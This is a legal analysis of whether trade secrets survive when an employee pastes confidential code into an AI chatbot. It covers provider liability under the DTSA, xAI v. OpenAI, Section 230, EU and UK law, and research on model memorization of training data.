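Judge Tigar held in *Trinidad* that Trinidad had not taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and Judge Rakoff held in *Heppner* that Heppner's chats were not confidential. Neither found that the information had become generally known. IPWatchdog goes further than either ruling when it concludes from them that typing confidential information into a public AI platform without safeguards is legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world.

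The UK's Upper Tribunal came closer to IPWatchdog's view in 2026. In remarks about the conduct of immigration lawyers, it said that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It did not have the same concern about closed tools. The tribunal was warning lawyers and did not decide whether a particular document was still secret. Its description of ChatGPT was also inaccurate, since other users cannot ordinarily read what someone types into it.

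Older US law supports the distinction between disclosing a secret to one recipient and disclosing it to the public. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court said that posting a secret on the internet does not necessarily destroy it if the posting is so obscure or short-lived that competitors do not learn of it. The secret in that case had spread too widely to stay protected. If a secret can survive an obscure or brief public posting, a chat that only the provider can open should not make it generally known.

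A court could accept this argument and still rule against the owner, because the owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the secret. Under *Monsanto*, disclosure to a single recipient with no duty of confidentiality can be enough to defeat the claim. The argument is therefore most useful to an owner who took precautions but whose secret was disclosed anyway. No court has ruled on it in a case about a chatbot, and Trinidad did not raise it.

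A secret typed into a chatbot could lose protection if the model repeated it to enough strangers. IPWatchdog notes that no reported decision has settled whether information is "readily ascertainable" because an AI system can produce it, but expects courts to treat such systems like other public sources. A model might also reconstruct a secret from public data without anyone having typed it in. The owner would then have little basis for a claim, because assembling lawfully public information generally does not create liability, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) reports that the trade secrets attorney John F. Marsh expects AI to broaden what counts as too easy to obtain to be protected. If he is right, some secrets will lose protection even at companies that never let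 employees use chatbots.

### Business accounts

A company that uses a business account has a better argument than Trinidad had, because the provider has promised to keep its prompts confidential. IPWatchdog compares the arrangement to a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a manufacturer of printing presses had given its drawings to outside suppliers under confidentiality agreements. Although the manufacturer had not always got the drawings back, a federal appeals court let the case go to trial because the law requires only reasonable precautions.

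No court has decided whether using a business account with an AI provider counts as a reasonable measure to keep information secret. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms come close to meeting the standard Braswell set in *Morgan*. A company that opted in to training on its data would have a much weaker argument that it had protected its secrets.

IPWatchdog doubts that a business account would be enough on its own to keep a secret protected. A court would probably also look at which employees could use the system, whether the company had rules about what they could type into it, and whether it trained them on those rules. An opponent could point out that Anthropic may retain some information to monitor abuse even under zero data retention, a negotiated arrangement in which a provider does not store prompts after answering. This objection seems weak, because companies also let outside accountants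 keep records. A stronger objection would be that the company let everyone paste whatever they liked into the chatbot.

### When an employee pastes without permission

The engineer's employer has the strongest argument against applying *Trinidad*, because it disclosed nothing itself. Trinidad and Monsanto both handed over their own information, but the engineer pasted in her employer's, from a personal account and against its wishes. The DTSA refers to the measures that "the owner" has taken to keep the information secret, so a court should ask what the employer did to prevent the paste. One employee's mistake does not prove that the employer was careless.

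Under ordinary trade secret law, a secret can survive a theft or a leak unless it becomes generally known. Otherwise, any employee could destroy a secret in a few seconds, and employers would have almost no protection. Ocean Tomo's *Trade Secret Protection in the Age of Large Language Models* compares disclosure through a chatbot to other types of disclosure, which suggests that the usual rules should apply.

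Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* is more pessimistic, warning that companies can lose trade secrets when employees upload them to consumer AI platforms. The warning is sensible advice for a company deciding how strict to be, but no court has yet applied *Trinidad* to an employer whose employee broke the rules. A provider that relied on the ruling would be asking a judge to extend it.

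Whether the code is still protected would probably depend on what the employer did to keep it secret. If the employer limited access to the code, made the engineer sign a confidentiality agreement and prohibited personal AI accounts, it should be able to show that it took reasonable measures. Providing an approved business account would help, because employees would have less reason to use personal ones. An employer that had no rule about AI, or knew that its staff were ignoring the rule and did nothing, would have more trouble. Because employees often break such rules, a provider's lawyers could ask whether the employer ever checked for violations.

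The employer's response after it discovers the paste also matters. The employer can ask the engineer to delete the chat, tell the provider that the code is secret and ask for its removal. If it does none of this, a court may doubt that it valued the secret. Whether its precautions were reasonable depends heavily on the facts, so a judge would often leave that question to a jury. A provider therefore could not count on ending the case with a motion to dismiss, the way OpenAI did against Trinidad.

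Trade secret laws in the EU and the UK also require the owner to take reasonable steps, so the employer would face much the same inquiry there. In England and Canada, it could also sue for breach of confidence. That claim does not separately require reasonable measures, but the information must still be confidential in nature. An employer with careless security might therefore still have a claim in England or Canada even if it had none in California.

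## When is a provider liable for receiving someone else's secret?

If the pasted code is still a trade secret, the engineer's employer must next show that the provider misappropriated it, which depends on what the provider did with the code and what it knew, or had reason to know, at the time. As of December 2026, no court appears to have held an AI provider liable for a secret that a user entered, so a judge would have to reason from cases about job applicants, software customers and rival firms.

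### What counts as misappropriation

Under the DTSA (18 U.S.C. § 1839(5)), a company can misappropriate a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it, but none of these acts is wrongful in itself. Acquisition is wrongful if the company knows or has reason to know that someone acquired the secret by "improper means". The term covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. It excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery.

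Disclosure or use without the owner's consent is wrongful if the company got the secret by improper means itself. It is also wrongful if, at the time, the company knew or had reason to know any of the following:

- the secret came through someone who had used improper means to get it;
- the secret came through someone who owed the owner a duty to protect it;
- the company had received the secret in circumstances that gave it a duty of its own.

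The engineer's case fits the rule about someone who owed the owner a duty, because she had the code legitimately through her job and did wrong by passing it on. The employer would have trouble showing that the provider had its own duty, because the consumer terms don't promise confidentiality. The employer could also argue that the provider acquired the code by improper means, since it received the code only through her breach.

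Under a separate rule, a company that uses or discloses a secret it received by accident or mistake is liable if, before "a material change" in its position, it knew or had reason to know that the information was a trade secret and had reached it that way. This rule fits a lawyer who uploads the wrong client's file better than an engineer who pastes code on purpose. The condition about a change in position protects a company that, for example, builds a production line around a formula before it learns that someone sent the formula by mistake. The rule about people who owe the owner a duty has no such condition. A judge can still take the company's investment into account, because in exceptional circumstances the DTSA allows an order that lets the company keep using the secret if it pays a reasonable royalty.

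In *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed what an owner must prove against someone who received a secret indirectly. The owner must show that it had a valid trade secret, that the recipient used or disclosed it without permission and with the necessary knowledge, and that the use or disclosure harmed the owner or benefited the recipient.

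In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put a heavier burden of proof on the owner of a secret. It reversed a $40 million verdict in *Comet Technologies v. XP Power* because the trial judge had made the defendant prove that the secrets were readily ascertainable, when the owner should have had to prove that they were not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets*. One of the three judges dissented, and in September Comet asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review.

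Having someone else's secret does not by itself count as using it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Justmed, Inc. v. Byce* (2010), a programmer who had fallen out with a small medical device company deleted its source code from its computers and kept the only copy. The court found that he had behaved improperly but had not misappropriated the code. He had not acquired it by improper means, because he already had it through his job, and he did not use it beyond registering a copyright and threatening to withhold it. The court defined use broadly, as any exploitation likely to harm the owner or enrich the defendant, but added that use generally involves reducing the secret's value to its owner. The case arose under Idaho law, whose definition of misappropriation is almost identical to the DTSA's.

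### xAI v. OpenAI

The ruling with the most relevant reasoning on an AI developer that receives a secret concerns a job interview, not a prompt. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in 2025. Eight xAI engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, according to Tishler (2026) in *XAI V. OpenAI*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden. xAI accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking its source code.

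Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, because xAI had described what its employees did but not what OpenAI did. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that she found "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged" the two men to copy the code. She let xAI amend the complaint, and the new version focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave OpenAI while it was recruiting him. OpenAI had already denied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the presentation took place, but Lin could not weigh that denial on a motion to dismiss.

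She dismissed the case again on June 15, 2026, this time without leave to amend. She gave her reasons in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California).

xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in the techniques he worked on for the Grok 4 model, recruited him for that reason, and asked him to present a past project to engineers in the same field. Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. If the question alone counted as inducement, any employer that asked it could face a lawsuit. Nothing in the complaint suggested that OpenAI had requested xAI's proprietary methods.

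A provider could make the same argument about prompts. It invites people to upload files and must expect some of them to contain secrets, but it does not ask for secrets, and its terms tell users to make sure they have the right to share what they upload. The employer would have a better claim if the provider had urged a rival's staff to paste in internal documents. The case would be harder to decide if the chatbot asked the engineer for the rest of the company's source code. The employer could say that the request went beyond an open invitation, and the provider could reply that programmers are used to being asked for context.

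### Why the word "confidential" was not enough

xAI also argued that OpenAI's engineers must have realized that they were hearing trade secrets. Li's slides allegedly gave details of how xAI trained its models, and the first slide carried the words "confidential material". Lin found that the label could support the claim only if she made three assumptions:

1. Li had shown the first slide or read the label aloud, although he might only have used the slides as notes.
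2. The interviewers had understood the label to mean xAI's confidential information, although it could have referred to Li's own nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI.
3. They had recognized the information as a trade secret, although a company may also mark material confidential because it is merely sensitive.

Each assumption had an obvious innocent alternative that xAI had alleged no facts to rule out. xAI had not given the court the slides either, so Lin could not tell how detailed they were. In another lawsuit, Li had invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI. Lin held that even if his silence suggested that he had, it showed nothing about what OpenAI knew.

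She contrasted this with *Genentech*, in which the drugmaker Genentech accused JHL Biotech, a Taiwanese startup, of using stolen documents to develop cheaper versions of its drugs. One defendant, whom JHL had hired on a Genentech employee's recommendation, allegedly received a paper copy of a technical report on the exact topic JHL was researching. The report had Genentech's name on it and was marked "CONFIDENTIAL" and "Internal Only", and someone had told him not to show it to others. Judge William Alsup held that these alleged facts gave the man reason to know that the report contained trade secrets and had been obtained improperly.

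Alsup's ruling is narrower than the contrast suggests. He dismissed the DTSA claim against this defendant, with leave to amend, because Genentech had not alleged that the man did anything after the DTSA took effect in May 2016. His reasoning about the label therefore let a claim under California's trade secret law proceed, although he treated the two laws as substantially the same for this purpose.

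The engineer's file looks more like Genentech's report than like Li's slides, because the label names the employer. But Li's slides mentioned xAI and Grok in several places, and Lin thought this made no difference, since OpenAI had asked an xAI employee to talk about his work. A provider could argue that it would expect a company's name on code uploaded by one of its engineers. Many employers let their staff use chatbots, so the label may show that the code is secret without showing that the engineer is breaking a promise by sharing it.

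### Passive receipt

Lin's second reason for rejecting the claim about the presentation was that OpenAI had only listened, which would not be enough even if it had known that Li was revealing trade secrets. She held that acquiring a secret under the DTSA requires some active conduct. Otherwise, she reasoned, the law would come close to punishing mere possession.

She relied partly on *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), in which a California appeals court said that "one does not ordinarily 'acquire' a thing inadvertently". Silvaco, a software company, had sued Intel for using a program into which another firm had copied Silvaco's secret source code. But according to Law Journal Newsletters (2011), the court decided the case mainly on the fact that Intel had only the machine-readable version of the program, never the source code. By contrast, a provider that receives pasted source code does have the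 secret.

xAI cited *JustMed*, in which the Ninth Circuit had used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that includes coming into possession of something. Lin answered that the definition did not address the difference between active and passive conduct. This is the most debatable part of her order, because people often come into possession of things without doing anything. On the other hand, the programmer in *JustMed* already had the code, so the Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider someone who merely receives a secret.

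Whether a provider receives prompts passively is open to argument. The user decides what to type, and the provider's computers accept it. But the provider built a service to collect this material, and it may profit from training on it. Coding agents strengthen the employer's argument. If the engineer asks an agent to fix a bug and it opens forty files she never mentioned, the provider's software has sought out the code. The provider would respond that the agent was acting only on her behalf. In *Genentech*, a JHL executive also claimed to have received secrets passively, and Alsup rejected the argument because she had allegedly sought them out.

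The difference between an interview and a prompt could help the provider, because OpenAI's interviewers were experts who could have understood what they heard, whereas no one may ever read the engineer's chat. But it could also help the secret's owner, because xAI could not say exactly what Li had disclosed, whereas a provider's logs would contain every line the engineer pasted, including the label. Those logs would make innocent explanations of the kind Lin described much less plausible.

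Other judges do not have to follow Lin's order, and the Ninth Circuit may review it. According to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI filed a notice of appeal in July 2026, on the same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay OpenAI's legal fees. Civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit often take more than a year, so the order probably still stands in December 2026. If the appeals court agrees that OpenAI had no reason to know about the secrets, it may not need to decide whether passive receipt can count as acquisition.

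### The pasted code, before and after a notice letter

The provider's legal position changes when it learns that it holds someone else's secret. Suppose the employer discovers the paste three months later and notifies the provider by letter.

| Stage | What the provider knows | Likely position under the DTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Probably nothing, unless a reviewer reads the file | Probably no misappropriation |
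| Notice letter | The employer says the code is secret and that the engineer had no right to share it | No liability for earlier innocent conduct, but later use or disclosure becomes risky |
| Continued use after notice | The same | Probably misappropriation, with a risk of extra damages |

The provider processes the code to answer the engineer's question. Under the approach in *JustMed*, the employer has a weak argument that this is a use of the secret, because the provider has fixed a bug for the employer's own engineer and has not reduced the value of the code. The provider may earn a subscription fee, but it would have earned the same fee if the question had not involved the secret.

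The employer has a stronger argument if a human reviewer reads the chat. If a contractor checking the quality of answers sees the employer's name above the word "confidential", the employer can argue that the provider then had reason to know the engineer shared the code without permission. The provider would reply that the contractor could not tell whether the engineer had permission. The contractor's reading may not be a wrongful use by itself, but anything the provider does with the code afterwards would be harder to defend.

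A letter from the employer removes most of the doubt about what the provider knows, because the employer can use it to identify the code, explain how the code is protected and state that the engineer acted without permission. The letter does not make the provider's earlier conduct wrongful, because liability under the DTSA depends on what the provider knew or had reason to know at the time of each use or disclosure.

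The employer may find it difficult to write a useful letter because it cannot see chats in a personal account, so it would need the engineer to supply the account name and the date of the chat. Before including the code itself, the employer should get the provider to agree to keep it confidential. Otherwise, it will disclose the secret a second time. If the employer writes only that some proprietary code may be on the provider's systems, the provider has little to search for and a reasonable excuse for doing nothing.

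The provider also needs a way to check the claim, because a company could demand the removal of code it does not own. Copyright law has a formal procedure for removal requests, and websites that promptly remove material after a proper notice can avoid liability. The DTSA has no equivalent, so it sets no deadline for the provider's response and does not guarantee protection for a provider that acts quickly.

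Silvaco also pursued Cypress Semiconductor, another customer of the firm that had copied its code. Proskauer's *Cypress Semiconductor Corp. v. Superior Court, 163 Cal. App. 4th 575 (2008)* explains that Cypress learned of a judgment against that firm in August 2003, and that Silvaco demanded in writing a month later that Cypress stop using the software. In May 2008, a California appeals court held that the time limit for suing such a customer starts when the owner has reason to suspect that the customer knows or should know that it has a trade secret, according to Weintraub's *Third Party Trade Secret Misappropriation and the Statute of Limitations* (2008). An employer that sends a notice letter and then waits therefore risks missing the deadline to sue. Under the DTSA, an owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

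If the provider keeps using the code after the letter, having received it innocently will not protect it for long. In *Pelican Bay v. Western Timber* (2019), the Oregon Court of Appeals considered a company that had received a competitor's secrets from a new employee. Even if the company received them innocently, using them after cease-and-desist letters could be misappropriation, according to LexPlug's *Pelican Bay Forest Prods., Inc. v. W. Timber Prods., Inc.* Oregon's law uses the same "knew or had reason to know" test as the DTSA, so a federal judge could easily adopt this reasoning.

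For a provider, continued use could include passing the chat to another reviewer or adding it to a set of test questions for new models. It is harder to say whether training a model on the code counts as use. Storing the chat is probably not misappropriation, since possession alone is not enough. The employer could still ask a judge to prevent a threatened use, as the Ninth Circuit allowed in *JustMed*, and the DTSA lets judges order a company to take active steps to protect a secret. Deleting the chat would be an obvious step, although the provider might have to preserve a copy as evidence during the dispute.

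Ignoring the letter could also increase what the provider owes. An owner can recover its actual losses plus any gains the defendant made from the misappropriation, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, a court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages and order the defendant to pay the owner's legal fees. Overlooking a letter through poor organization may not count as willful and malicious, but a provider whose lawyers read it and decided to do nothing would be in a much weaker position.

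### Can software give a company "reason to know"?

Before the provider receives any letter, the employer's best argument is that the provider's software had processed the confidentiality label. This argument has some force because AI providers do far more with users' text than an ordinary storage company does. Classifiers check prompts for abuse, and the chatbot has to interpret the file to find the bug. The chatbot might even begin its answer by noting that the file is marked confidential, which the employer's lawyers would certainly quote in court.

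The employer could also argue that a provider can have "reason to know" even if nobody actually knew. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of US law, says that deliberate ignorance will not necessarily protect a defendant. A provider could look deliberately ignorant if it has software read prompts and then argues that no person read them.

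The provider would answer that a company normally knows what its employees and other agents know, and that software is neither. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades made by automated programs, offers some support. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when deciding what the company knew. Those programs always responded to the same input in the same way, so the court did not settle the question for AI systems whose behavior the programmer cannot fully predict.

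Treating automatic scanning as enough to give a provider reason to know about a secret would also cause practical problems. Many harmless emails have the word "confidential" at the bottom, and even a system that read a file perfectly could not tell from it whether the employer had approved the use of the chatbot. Under this rule, every email company that checks messages for viruses would have reason to know about the trade secrets in its customers' mail. The rule would also discourage providers from building filters that detect and remove other people's secrets, since each detection could be used against them.

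The provider has the better argument when its systems process the code the same way as millions of other prompts. Its argument weakens if the software produces a specific warning that reaches an employee, or should have reached one. It would be weaker still if the provider ran a program to pick out unusually valuable source code from users' chats. Because the provider would be deliberately searching for such code, it would find it difficult to claim that it didn't know about the code or received it passively.

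### Liability for other people's acts

An employer is often liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability, and xAI tried to use it to hold OpenAI responsible for what Li, Fraiture and others had done.

Before the first hearing, Lin set out her provisional view in the *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She thought an employer was not liable for secrets that a recruit stole before starting work, unless the employer later used them or the recruit used them on the job, at least partly for the employer's benefit. Fraiture had allegedly copied xAI's source code to his own device about a month before he joined OpenAI, but xAI had no facts to show that he used it there. Holding OpenAI liable anyway would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing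 liability based on mere possession", Lin wrote. Li never worked for OpenAI. Tishler points out that xAI had obtained an emergency order to keep him from starting, which protected its secrets but undermined its argument that OpenAI had benefited from them. Lin rejected the vicarious liability claim in her February ruling.

The engineer has an even weaker connection to the provider than Li had to OpenAI. She is a customer, and a company is not ordinarily responsible for its customers' broken promises to others. But the provider could be vicariously liable for its own staff. If a reviewer copies a technique from the engineer's code into one of the provider's products, the provider would probably be responsible even if its rules prohibited the copying, because the reviewer was doing the provider's work. If the reviewer instead sold the code to a competitor of the engineer's employer, the provider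 could argue that the reviewer had acted only for personal gain. Some reviewers work for outside contractors, and the provider might dispute its responsibility for them too.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) can block a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection does not extend to intellectual property law, which is usually thought to include trade secrets, but Congress specified that the DTSA is not a law "pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of other federal statutes.

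A federal court in Massachusetts reached that conclusion in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* in October 2018. A franchise company had sued Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, over six negative reviews of one of its franchisees. Libation Law Blog's *Why Glassdoor Wasn’t Liable for Craft Beer Cellar’s Reviews* (2018) explains that Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV treated removing one review and then accepting a revised version as ordinary editorial choices about other people's content. He also dismissed the DTSA claim because of Congress's declaration. Law professor Eric Goldman, who had already reached the same view of the clause, wrote in *Section 230 Applies to Defend Trade Secret Act Claims* that he believed no court had discussed the question before. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the wording of the clause leaves them little room to disagree.

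Owners can also sue under state trade secret laws, which the DTSA's clause does not cover. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that only federal intellectual property laws are exempt from Section 230, so a provider in California could also raise Section 230 as a defense against state claims. The Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that state intellectual property laws are exempt too.

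How much Section 230 helps an AI provider depends on the employer's complaint. If the engineer shares a public link to her chat and a competitor finds the code there, the provider has, much like Glassdoor, displayed something a user wrote. Section 230 would give it a good defense, at least for the part of the conversation she typed. The law would help little if the employer complained that the provider itself had used the code, because that claim does not treat the provider as a publisher.

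Suppose instead that the chatbot repeats the code to a stranger. The provider could argue that the words came from the engineer. The employer would answer that the provider's own model composed the reply. The employer could also cite the oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), where Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect content that an AI system generates. His remark is not a ruling, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

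Recent decisions have made Section 230 a less dependable defense. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in New York refused, at an early stage of the case, to apply it to EZ Lynk, whose platform connects vehicles to diagnostic and customization software (Proskauer, *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer*). The US government had alleged that EZ Lynk worked with the makers of software that disabled emission controls. A year later the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok because Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A provider that raises Section 230 in California and loses at the start will normally have to litigate the rest of the case before it can appeal.

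### The EU and the UK

EU law could be less favorable to a company that receives a secret. Article 4 of the Trade Secrets Directive (2016), which member states have written into their national laws, makes it unlawful for a person to acquire, use or disclose a trade secret if they "knew or ought, under the circumstances, to have known" that it came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. The engineer would have disclosed the secret unlawfully if pasting it breached a duty of confidentiality to her employer.

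Because the rule covers acquisition as well as use, an EU employer might be able to sue before the provider does anything with the code. If a reviewer recognized a stolen file, the provider's continued use of it could become unlawful. The employer could also argue that receiving the file was unlawful if the provider should have known from the start that it was stolen. The provider could use Lin's reasoning to argue that passive receipt is not acquisition, but the Directive does not define "acquisition", and a European court would not have to adopt a California judge's reading.

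The Directive also lets a court allow a company to pay compensation instead of ordering it to stop using a secret. This applies if the company did not know, when it used the secret, that it had been disclosed unlawfully, and if an order to stop would harm the company disproportionately. The compensation cannot exceed what a license would have cost for the period in question. This could matter to a provider that would otherwise have to withdraw a product.

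The UK adopted the Directive's rules in 2018, before it left the EU, and has kept them alongside its older law of confidence. The leading case on innocent recipients is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013). Trine Sig had left Vestergaard, a maker of insecticide-treated mosquito nets, to help set up a competitor. A scientist who had consulted for Vestergaard used its secrets to develop the new company's net. Sig did not have the secrets and did not know that the scientist had used them. The court held that she was not liable, even though she had a duty of confidentiality to Vestergaard and had benefited from the product.

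Lord Neuberger, who wrote the judgment, explained that liability for breach of confidence depends on the defendant's conscience. Someone who receives information without realizing it is confidential can become liable once they learn that it is. In England, a provider would probably not be liable while the engineer's code sat unread among millions of other chats, since it is hard to argue that a classifier's scan affects anyone's conscience. Once someone at the provider read the employer's letter, the company would have to respect the code's confidentiality.

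## Does training a model on prompts count as using the secret?

No court appears to have decided whether an AI provider misappropriates a trade secret by training a model on a prompt that contains it. The engineer's employer could allege use, meaning that the provider improved its product with the code, disclosure, meaning that the model gave the code to somebody else, or both. Either claim could succeed without the other, so a provider could be liable for use even if the model never repeated a line of the code. For either claim, the employer must also show that the provider knew or had reason to know that it held someone else's secret without permission.

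### How a prompt enters training

The provider starts with the chats its terms allow it to train on, and it may drop those that are repetitive, abusive or unhelpful.

OpenAI then uses a program called Privacy Filter to find and mask names, phone numbers and similar details in training data, according to its *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025). The company released a Privacy Filter tool to the public in April 2026, and the legal blog Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that it also detects account numbers and private dates.

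The last step changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The training software feeds the model text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has it predict each next token. It then calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

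The gradient measures how the loss, averaged over a batch of texts, would change if each weight changed. The learning rate sets the size of the step. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model with one billion weights, describes 100,000 training steps, each averaging over about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. A single passage therefore supplied about one 518,000th of the average in any step that included it.

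What the model learns from the engineer's chat also depends on the type of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict all the text it receives. In fine-tuning, a later stage that teaches it how to respond, it often learns to predict only the answer, with the user's message as context. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves through "further training" on conversations, but it does not specify the method. If OpenAI trains the model to predict only the answers, the model learns to produce the chatbot's reply and not the engineer's prompt, but the reply may still contain most of the code, with the bug fixed.

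### Why removing names leaves the secret behind

Suppose a chemist asks a chatbot why her company's primer keeps cracking and types in the recipe: 62% resin, 31% solvent and 7% hardener, baked for nine minutes at 140 degrees. A filter that deletes her name and the company's name protects her privacy, but any competitor who reads the rest can still make the primer. Deleting names removes most of the harm from personal data because that harm usually comes from the link to a person, but it leaves in place the content that makes a formula or an algorithm valuable.

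Filtering could even weaken the employer's position. The company's name and the word "confidential" are the best signs that the engineer's code belongs to someone. If software removes them, anyone at the provider who later reads the code has less reason to suspect a secret, and the employer has less to search for if it ever gets access to the training data. A stricter filter could delete every unusual algorithm, but it could not distinguish secret algorithms from recently published ones, and it would also delete much of what makes code useful for training.

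### Training as use

The American Law Institute's Restatement defines use as broadly as *JustMed* did, covering any exploitation of the secret that is likely to harm the owner or enrich the defendant. Its examples include relying on a secret "to assist or accelerate research or development". The defendant does not have to use the whole secret or keep it in its original form.

Training a commercial model fits this definition fairly well, since the provider does it to improve a product it sells. OpenAI tells users that sharing their content "helps our models become more accurate". An employer's lawyer would present that sentence as an admission that OpenAI benefits.

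The provider's best reply is that one prompt has almost no effect on the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training adjusts a model's weights slightly and that the model does not keep copies of what it processes. The Restatement gives this reply some support, because a defendant has not used a secret if the secret contributes so little that the defendant's product can be said to derive from other sources.

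One paste might contribute very little to a model's earnings. Two hundred lines of code come to perhaps 2,000 tokens, and VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion. If a provider earned $10 billion from a similar model and the money were divided equally among the tokens, the engineer's employer could claim about $1.50.

The employer would answer that some tokens are more valuable than others. One unpublished algorithm could teach a model something it could not learn elsewhere, while a thousand ordinary web pages may teach it nothing new. The employer might add that providers collect chats because they are valuable, but a large collection can be valuable even if removing any single chat would make no noticeable difference.

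A court would probably do better to ask what the model gained from the code. If the model became slightly better at spotting a common type of bug, the provider benefited from the file but not from the secret, because common bugs are not secret. If it learned to apply the employer's algorithm, the provider would be exploiting what makes the code valuable. A model is more likely to learn the algorithm when the training set is small and specialized. A provider that fine-tuned a chip-design assistant on 10,000 prompts, fifty of which showed one company's layout method, would have trouble arguing that the company's contribution was negligible.

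Customers who only use the finished model are in a safer position. In *Silvaco*, the California appeals court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe, and so does not use the recipe as the baker does. A company that asks the model a question looks more like the diner, while a provider that trains on a secret looks more like the baker. Lawyers at DLA Piper expect disputes over whether defendants can be liable when they never had direct access to the underlying inputs.

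An owner suing for misappropriation does not have to prove bad intent, but there is a knowledge requirement, which will often protect a provider that trained on the code before anyone complained. Troutman Pepper Locke omits this requirement when it warns that a company whose training data includes someone else's confidential information faces a misappropriation claim "regardless of intent".

### When a model repeats the secret

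For a disclosure claim, the employer needs to show that the secret reached someone who had no right to it, but not that the provider gained anything. The model can disclose the secret without repeating the code word for word, because a trade secret is information, not a particular piece of writing. Explaining the algorithm clearly to a competitor would do as much damage as printing the source code.

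If a model could repeat the code but never has, the provider probably hasn't disclosed it. The employer could ask a judge to prevent a threatened disclosure, but it would need evidence that the threat was real. The employer's argument would be stronger if the provider released the weights for anyone to download, since the provider could no longer block particular answers or withdraw the model.

Copyright courts disagree about whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA, holding that OpenAI had reproduced song lyrics in its models' weights. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that prompting the live system was enough to establish this, without any disclosure by the developer. A week earlier, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model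 was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Both were first-instance rulings and open to appeal.

The Munich reasoning could help a trade secret owner argue that the provider still has the secret, but having a secret is not misappropriation. The method of proof in that case is more useful, because an employer could also try to show that the public chatbot produces its code.

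### Do models repeat text they saw once?

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, showed in *The Secret Sharer* that a model can repeat a secret it should not have learned from its training data. They added one sentence with an invented social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they gave the model the beginning of the number, it produced the rest. The sentence appeared only once in the data, but the training software went through the data many times.

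The researchers called such planted secrets canaries and invented a measure of how well a model had memorized one:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real secret)

Suppose the secret is one of a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the model assigns the real number a higher probability than any other, the number's rank is 1 and its exposure is about 30. If the number ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1, which is no better than guessing.

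Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests the next words of an email and was trained on messages from millions of users. They inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences. The model showed almost no sign of memorizing a canary that appeared once. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, meaning the canary was about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative but still too unlikely for the researchers to extract.

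Later experiments with larger models support the idea that repetition matters most. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and exam questions into the training data up to 256 times each, then ran four tests for whether a model had trained on a text. The table shows the best test's score for the larger model and larger dataset. The score is the chance that the test ranks a text the model trained on above one it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

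| Times the text appeared | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

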